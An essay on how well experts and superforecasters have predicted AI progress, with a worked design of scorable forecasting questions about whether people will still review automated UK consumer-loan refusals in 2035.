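The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics, and compared them with what happened. The experts did only slightly better than chance and often worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not.

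Experts who explained most events with one big idea forecast less accurately than those who combined several. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2022 essays, many of which rest on a single mechanism, such as the profit motive or customer demand. Either may be real, but a forecaster who relies on one alone is likely to be overconfident.

Tetlock and his colleagues later found that some people forecast much better than others. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, the best participants stayed accurate year after year and became the first superforecasters. But most of the tournament's questions had an answer within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy had fallen towards chance at around five years, and the 2022 respondents were forecasting 13 years ahead.

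Superforecasters have done badly on AI. In the summer and autumn of 2022, while Pew and Elon were running their canvassing, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated future risks and technical progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Their Brier scores on that event would be about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

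Both groups also underestimated how well AI systems would do on several standard tests, the superforecasters more so. Participants had expected green hydrogen to become cheaper faster than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions with known answers.

The institute later wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

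### From benchmarks to institutions

Even if experts have underestimated AI, they may not have underestimated how soon people will stop checking its decisions. Whether a lender keeps its loan officers, for example, also depends on the law, wages, customers and the people in charge.

The RAND review distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and finds that some disagreement among forecasters comes from mixing them up. The distinction matters because a large change in a forecast of capability can produce a much smaller change in a forecast of deployment. Suppose a forecaster thought in 2022 that there was a 60% chance of software good enough to decide all loan applications by 2035, and a 30% chance that most lenders would let it do so if it existed. She would put the chance of both at 18%. If she now raises the first figure to 95% and keeps the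 second, the chance of both rises by only about ten points, to 28.5%.

The forecasts could also err in the opposite direction. Respondents in 2009–10 expected too much change from institutions. Robodebt needed only software far simpler than today's AI to remove officials from decisions, and better technology probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme.

Benchmarks are also easier to forecast because they have fixed rules and frequent results, so a forecaster can extend a trend and find out within months whether she was wrong. Human oversight has no comparable series of measurements. Institutions also react to predictions about them. Kerry Kelley, who worked for an internet domain company, argued in 2006 that the question itself was a sign that the disaster it described would not happen, because people inside the industry were worried enough to prevent it. A forecast of lost control can turn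 out wrong if a parliament believes it and requires human reviewers.

Skill at predicting test scores is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting oversight. Finding out who predicts oversight well requires asking forecasters questions about it and checking their answers against what happens.

### A 2035 question that someone could score

The 2022 question, which Pew Research Center published with the results in 2023, covered most technology-aided decisions in everyone's life. A question that someone can score has to be much narrower. One version, using the lender's business as the example, would be:

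*What is the probability that at least 50% of UK consumer-loan refusals in 2035 will reach the applicant before any employee of the lender has opened the application?*

| 2022 wording | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Machines, bots and systems "powered by artificial intelligence" | Any software, including a fixed rule |
| "Designed to allow" control | What lenders actually did |
| "Easily be in control" | An employee opened the application before the refusal went out |
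| "Most" decisions | At least 50% of refusals |
| Decisions "relevant to their lives" | Consumer-loan refusals in the UK |
| "By 2035" | From 1 January to 31 December 2035 |
| Yes or no | Any probability from 0% to 100% |

The organisers would also have to say in advance who decides the answer. They could ask the UK's financial regulator to draw 2,000 refusals at random from lenders' records and check the access logs. The margin-of-error formula, which wasn't valid for the 2022 canvassing, would be valid here because the sample would be random, and the margin would be about 2.2 percentage points. If the regulator hadn't published a result by the end of 2036, the organisers would cancel the question and score nobody. Forecasters would run a real risk of spending years on a question that nobody pays to answer.

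Opening a file is a low standard. An officer who glances at it for two seconds would count, so a low share of unchecked refusals could still hide a lot of nominal oversight. The rewritten question also leaves out the applicant's own control. Two companion questions would cover some of this:

- *What is the probability that at least 80% of refused applicants who ask for a human review in 2035 will get one within 14 days, from someone with the authority to lend?*
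- *If auditors insert 1,000 wrongly refused applications into lenders' review queues in 2035, what is the probability that reviewers will correct at least half of them?*

A forecaster might answer 85%, 70% and 20%. She would be predicting that software will refuse most applicants by itself, that people will be able to reach a human who can overrule it, and that the human will usually fail to spot a mistake. In 2022 she would have had to give a single yes-or-no answer covering all three.

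The three questions cover one industry in one country. The organisers would need similar ones about benefits, hiring and medical tests, because a forecaster who is right about banks may be wrong about hospitals. They could also ask each question for 2028 and 2031. Well before 2035, the early results would show whose forecasts deserve more weight and let the other forecasters see their mistakes.
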